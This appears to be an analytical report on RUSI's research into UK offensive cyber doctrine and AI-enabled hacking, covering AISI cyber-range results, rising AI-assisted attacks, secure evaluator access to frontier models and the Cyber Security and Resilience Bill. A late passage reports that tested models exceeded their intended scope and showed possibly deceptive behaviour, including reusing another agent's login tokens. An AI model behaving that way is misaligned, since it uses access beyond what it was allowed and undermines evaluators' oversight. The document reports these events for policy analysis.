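Its central idea is the "doctrine of cognitive effect", which aims to change how an adversary behaves by interfering with the technology it relies on. For example, making a server work badly for weeks may lead its users to distrust their data, their equipment and one another, whereas destroying it may achieve little if the adversary can replace it in a day. The NCF does not normally acknowledge its operations, because operators sometimes want the target not to realise it has been attacked.

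This secrecy makes deterrence difficult. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker afterwards, and deterrence by denial means making the attack fail or take more effort than it is worth. A threat of punishment works only if the other side knows what it might suffer and believes the threat. The NCF wrote that there was limited evidence that cyber operations work as a primary means of deterrence, and gave them a supporting role alongside diplomacy, sanctions and military force.

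In *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, six experts assessed the document for RUSI. Tim Stevens of King's College London read it as a rejection of deterrence by punishment, which he supported. He wrote that cyber operations are poor at coercion and that attackers usually go unpunished. He thought denial was still implicit in the NCF's approach. By contrast, *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a RUSI paper from August 2025, called for a full range of deterrent responses, possibly including covert ones.

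Rory Cormac thought the document was realistic about what the NCF can achieve, but three of the other experts raised doubts. Erica Lonergan thought the doctrine relied on "untested and underspecified assumptions" that unreliable, ambiguous tools could change an adversary's behaviour as intended. She also saw a conflict between hiding an operation and using it to send a message. Dan Lomas noted that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the NCF, had been quiet about it. Pia Hüsch of RUSI pointed out that many states reject Britain's reading of sovereignty in cyberspace, a reading that gives Britain more room to operate lawfully.

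Lonergan's objection is the most serious. The NCF partly concedes it in its own document, writing that operators can usually tell whether a system has stopped working but find it harder to tell whether this kept the adversary from its goals.

### Campaigning and restraint

In September 2025 RUSI and the NCF launched the UK Cyber Effects Network to encourage research on these questions. The network is part of the research group that Sullivan directs, and MacColl leads RUSI's work on it. Conrad Prince introduced it in RUSI's *Encouraging New Thinking on Offensive Cyber Operations*, where he argued that American ideas dominated the subject and did not always suit smaller democracies. According to RUSI (2026), in its first year the network held workshops, a day-long scenario exercise and a research symposium, and gave fellowships to 11 early-career people. RUSI and the NCF renewed it in May 2026.

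The liveliest dispute in its work is over how often Britain should attack. RUSI's *Towards a British Approach to Cyber Campaigning*, by guest authors Monica Kello and Richard Harknett, called for continuous, linked operations. They compared cyber conflict to wrestling, in which opponents are always in contact and each tries to put the other off balance. On this view, a country that waits to retaliate has already given up the initiative. They wanted Britain to create "operational friction" by making an adversary's systems unreliable and its people suspicious of each other. A middle power could do this, they argued, by concentrating on a few targets where a small intervention does a lot of damage.

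Their main example is Operation Cronos, the National Crime Agency's campaign against the ransomware gang LockBit. Police disrupted the gang's systems and exposed its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, whom many other criminals already disliked. Associates distanced themselves and the gang never properly recovered. Cronos is good evidence that distrust can damage a criminal business that depends on its reputation, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence service, whose officers have salaries, offices and state backing. Cronos was also very public, unlike most NCF operations.

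Kello and Harknett developed the argument in a collection that the network published in July 2026. *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) also includes several other views. Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos argued that the commitment to responsibility might prevent effective campaigns in wartime. DW, a serving NCF official writing under initials, thought the existing principles were valuable but could become too restrictive by the 2030s.

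Charl van der Walt, Zohra Hamila, Richard Derbyshire and Adam Ridley defended those principles. They argued that Russia and China also work under constraints, though theirs serve deniability and control of the narrative. They added that precision, accountability and calibration can make British operations more effective if planners stop treating cyberspace as a purely technical matter. Neil Ashdown raised a more practical doubt, writing that constant campaigning demands a lot even of a major cyber power and that Britain has usually made do with compromise and limited resources.

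The case for restraint seems stronger in peacetime. Kello and Harknett claimed that taking the initiative costs less than recovering from attacks, but their commentary gave no figures. The NCF itself has warned that repeatedly targeting the same adversary may only encourage it to improve its defences. In war, however, disabling an enemy's equipment for a few hours can matter even if it changes nobody's thinking.

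### What the sponsorship means for RUSI

The NCF sponsors the network and paid for the collection. Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes wrote in the NCF's foreword that the network was a way to "inform and drive" the national and international conversation. The force has an interest in how that conversation goes. In 2023 it described public engagement as crucial to its "licence to operate".

The editors, however, acknowledged the funding and stated that the authors' views were not those of RUSI or the NCF. Some of the views are also awkward for the sponsor. In the conclusion, Prince asked what the NCF's fundamental role is and doubted that it could be the government's only organisation for cyber effects.

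Sponsorship is more likely to influence which questions people ask. Judging by the editors' summaries, the seven chapters differ on how Britain should conduct offensive operations, but none argues that it should conduct far fewer. Lonergan and Lomas published their criticisms through RUSI more than two years before the network existed. None of this shows that the NCF changed anyone's conclusions, and Sullivan is neither an editor of the collection nor a named author of a chapter. But his group now has a financial relationship with an organisation whose work it assesses, and readers of RUSI's work on offensive cyber should know that.

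The editors wrote that researchers have almost no primary evidence about NCF operations, so independent funding alone would not let them test whether the doctrine works. In 2023 Joe Devanny, another of the six experts, said the NCF had set a good example on transparency and suggested that it also publicise specific successes, as the National Crime Agency does. To test the doctrine, outside researchers would also need to see some of the NCF's failures.

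## AI and the regulation of cyber security, 2025 to 2026

Outside researchers know more about AI-enabled hacking than about the National Cyber Force's operations, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and publishes the results. Sullivan appears to have published nothing on AI-enabled attacks, AISI or the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. RUSI's work on these subjects comes from his colleagues and from guest authors.

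### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

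Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That was largely true of its cyber testing, which it had begun under the old name. But its earlier remit had included AI's effects on society, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches those effects, objected that ministers had removed bias from the remit. A biased system can harm the people it makes decisions about without anyone attacking it, so an institute that focuses on malicious use will miss this harm.

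In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel, a senior research fellow in Sullivan's group, cited the renaming as one sign of "securitisation", which means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers. She accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, deserves some attention of this kind, but worried that a few officials and companies would decide who may use the models, with little public debate. She also thought the attention on frontier models could distract organisations from basic protections, such as proper login controls and defences against phishing.

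### Whether AI favours attackers

*AI and Cyber*, an earlier RUSI commentary, argued that much of the anxiety about AI was premature. It said that forecasts relied heavily on words such as "could" and "may", which implied that forecasters had little experience to go on, and that they tended to overlook what AI could do for defenders. This criticism was fair at the time, but a lack of evidence about a new technology does not mean that the danger is small.

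In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, an article for the University of Oxford, the former NCSC head Ciaran Martin (2025) recalled that The Economist had illustrated cyber war in 2010 with a city skyline under attack, and that the American defence secretary Leon Panetta had warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". Cyberspace has since seen a great deal of harm but no global catastrophe. Martin asked whether this uneasy balance would hold as AI advanced.

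The answer depends on what has kept the balance so far. One likely factor is that the most damaging attacks need skilled people and months of preparation, which few groups other than governments have the resources for, and governments have to consider retaliation. Cheap AI that supplied the skill would remove a constraint on criminals and smaller states, but it would not make governments less worried about retaliation.

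In May 2026 RUSI published *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan on a model that seemed to supply some of that skill. A preview version of Claude Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, had reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Tuncdogan noted that nobody had disclosed how severe they were, although 14 of the 22 flaws that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox were high-severity. Code that exploits a browser flaw unknown to the developer can sell for a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. Research by RAND, an American think tank, found that exploits for unknown flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years.

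Tuncdogan expected the greatest danger to come before defenders adapted. He compared the new models with Metasploit and other hacking tools that became widely available in the 2000s. Attackers used these tools, but defenders also used them to test their own systems, and they became standard for both. He thought AI would follow the same course, and that human skill would still decide the outcome in areas AI had not automated, such as insider threats.

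The comparison is useful but probably too reassuring, because after defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write, test and install a patch, perhaps on equipment that a hospital cannot switch off. Some old systems no longer receive patches.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. According to Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), published by the news site The Record, Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. A criminal loses very little if an AI agent crashes a server, but if a bank's defensive agent wrongly shuts down its payment system, the bank suffers the same kind of disruption an attack could cause.

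Defenders have still benefited from frontier models. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using them to look for errors in a test version of their own research platform. AISI reported that the engineers found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A council with a small IT team would find this harder, because AISI has unusually skilled staff and could choose when to run the exercise.

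### AISI's tests of hacking ability

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into and take over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so more than one company was making progress.

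AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

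Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the models from helping with hacking. An ordinary customer would have to get around them.
- No security team was watching the network. In a real company, staff might have noticed the intruder and disconnected the affected machines.
- A setup error gave the models a head start, so the result says less about how easily they could break in from outside.

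The lack of defenders matters most, but a five-hour attack that began on a Friday night could be over before anyone at a small company looked at the alerts. The disabled safeguards matter less if the attacker is a government with its own models or a criminal using a model without safeguards.

The private testing company Irregular has also tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra failed most of the hard challenges on real products, even though it takes over a simulated company every time.

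Even so, the complaint that fears about AI rest on conditional language is out of date after these results. The results also suggest that a lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier to attackers, although none of them shows that Martin's equilibrium has ended. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience.

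### AI in real attacks

Richard Horne set out the NCSC's main forecast in his RUSI lecture in June 2026. He said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale, RUSI reported. "Likely" here means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. In an earlier assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC said only that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The newer forecast is easier to check because it predicts a particular kind of attack by a particular date.

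Events since then suggest that attackers may not need until 2028. In September software companies were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He expected this because attackers could now find and exploit, at great scale, flaws that organisations had tolerated for years, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

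Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes how attackers take AI-agent software that professionals built to test clients' defences, and run it on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC said the tools had changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks, but exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability.

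The rise partly reflects what organisations notice and report, and they may be looking harder for AI than in the summer. But it fits Tuncdogan's prediction of a dangerous period before defenders adapt. It also supports Hurel's point about neglected basics, since an organisation that had fixed its known flaws would have been much safer from these attacks.

### Dependence on American models

If defenders need the best models, Britain needs reliable access to them. Tuncdogan warned that a foreign supplier's pricing or safety rules, or its government's export controls, could interrupt that access. Defenders would also have to show the supplier sensitive source code and system plans.

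The US government soon proved him right about export controls. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. One reason was a disagreement over a suspected flaw that might let users bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer because it could not easily separate foreigners from Americans. Hurel wrote that the episode showed users in allied countries could lose access to a frontier model overnight. Ben Lipczynski of the IT services company Origina told SC Media UK that a tool that a foreign government can restrict is "an operational risk, beyond just a technology issue".

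Tuncdogan did not think Britain could build everything itself. He wanted defenders to use the best commercial models for ordinary work and British-controlled models, many based on open-source software, for secret or sensitive code. A platform run from the UK could send each task to a suitable model and switch suppliers if one became unavailable.

This is a sensible precaution, but it has a drawback whose size he did not estimate. If the British models are weaker, the most sensitive systems will get the less thorough inspection, while a hostile state may use the best model it can obtain. He partly addressed this by proposing that organisations run both kinds of tool and tell the NCSC and AISI what the British ones miss, so that public money could go where the gaps are worst.

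### RUSI's taskforce on frontier AI

The main AI project in Sullivan's group is about how outsiders can test models safely. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly ask independent evaluators to look for dangerous capabilities before or after a release. Evaluators need good access to the models to do this well, but granting it may expose a company's most valuable secrets.

RUSI set up the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce to work on this problem. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May, presents the results and draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere. Sullivan is not an author of the paper or a listed member of the taskforce.

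The paper distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information and may allow further training. "White-box" access covers everything, including the training data and the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). More access allows better testing but also increases what could be stolen. The paper includes a matrix that rates the severity of each risk for each type of access, so that companies can match protections to the test instead of refusing access.

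They sorted the risks into three classes:

- **Adversarial exploitation** is deliberate. A state, a criminal, a competitor or an insider uses the access to steal, alter or misuse the model.
- **Unintentional compromise** involves no adversary at first. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network.
- **Model misbehaviour** comes from the model's own training or design. The model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

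The paper concentrated on the first two and on human responsibility for them. Within months the third had become a problem at AISI itself, when models in tests during the summer of 2026 went further than the institute intended. AISI told CyberScoop that its choices had "to some degree" enabled this, because it had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards. But it also described "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" more severe than it had anticipated. OpenAI said on the same day that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused login tokens left by another agent to try to recover accounts.

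Hurel and colleagues recommended giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. They were writing mainly about people, but their advice would have helped here too. A tester can apply the same rule to the model by restricting what it can reach on the internet and removing old credentials before a test.

Two limits of the project matter more for national security. Google sponsored it and had employees on the taskforce. A developer has an interest in strict controls on the people who test its products, although the paper also criticises companies for allowing too little access. The paper also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The NCSC later found attackers using such models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

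In RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), George Balston, a taskforce member from the evaluation body AVERI, urged the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminal use of them became routine. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in such use.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to make British organisations harder to attack. They can require this of organisations, but they cannot control most of the models that attackers use. The Bill updates 2018 regulations covering essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some online services.

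The bill extends regulation to managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. They are the most important addition because an intruder who takes over one may reach hundreds of its clients. The bill also covers large data centres and companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use, for instance by car chargers. Regulators could add individual suppliers whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service.

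These companies would have to take appropriate and proportionate steps to manage their risks. They would also have to report serious incidents quickly. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) sets out the timetable:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of an incident, the company sends a short notice that identifies itself, the service and the incident.
2. Within 72 hours it sends a fuller report on the nature of the incident and its effects, as far as it knows them.
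3. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres then work out which customers the incident has probably harmed, and tell them.

Companies would have to report significant breaches to both the regulator and the NCSC. They would have to do so even if a breach had not yet interrupted a service, which the present rules do not generally require. This could make the evidence on attacks much better, because few ransomware victims report attacks at present and spies who quietly copy data don't interrupt services. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures.

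Ministers added to the bill as it went through Parliament. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they proposed new measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. Such a power would revive Sullivan's objection, made over Huawei, that political choices were being presented as technical ones. An amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so companies do not yet know exactly what the amendment will require.

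As of 5 December 2026 the bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to look at the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### Markets and regulators

Much of the economy would fall outside the bill. Retailers and carmakers are not essential services under the 2018 regulations, so the bill would not have placed direct duties on Marks & Spencer or Jaguar Land Rover, although it could cover the companies that run their IT.

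For companies outside the bill, the government still relies mainly on advice and self-interest. In a February 2026 paper on rebooting the UK's cyber strategy, Sullivan's colleagues Jamie MacColl and Joseph Jarnecki argued against leaving security to market forces. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover illustrates the problem, because a company has little reason to pay to prevent its suppliers' losses. Customers can't easily punish weak security either, because they rarely see it until something goes wrong.

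AI strengthens this argument. When attacks needed scarce human effort, a small company could reasonably hope that criminals would ignore it. That hope is less reasonable when attacks can be automated with little effort, and a supplier with weak security endangers its customers as well as itself.

The usual objection to regulation is its cost, which would burden small suppliers most. A company can also meet a list of requirements without being much safer. But the voluntary approach has been tried for a long time, and Prince and Sullivan were already suggesting regulation in 2019.

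A more immediate worry is that regulators may not be able to enforce the new rules. About a dozen bodies enforce the 2018 regulations, and they differ in size and technical knowledge. The bill would give them more companies to supervise and more reports to read. It would let them recover their costs through fees, which should help with budgets, but they would still have to compete with banks, technology companies and the NCSC for a small pool of specialists. A regulator that couldn't hire enough of them could receive a report within 24 hours but have nobody free to act on it.
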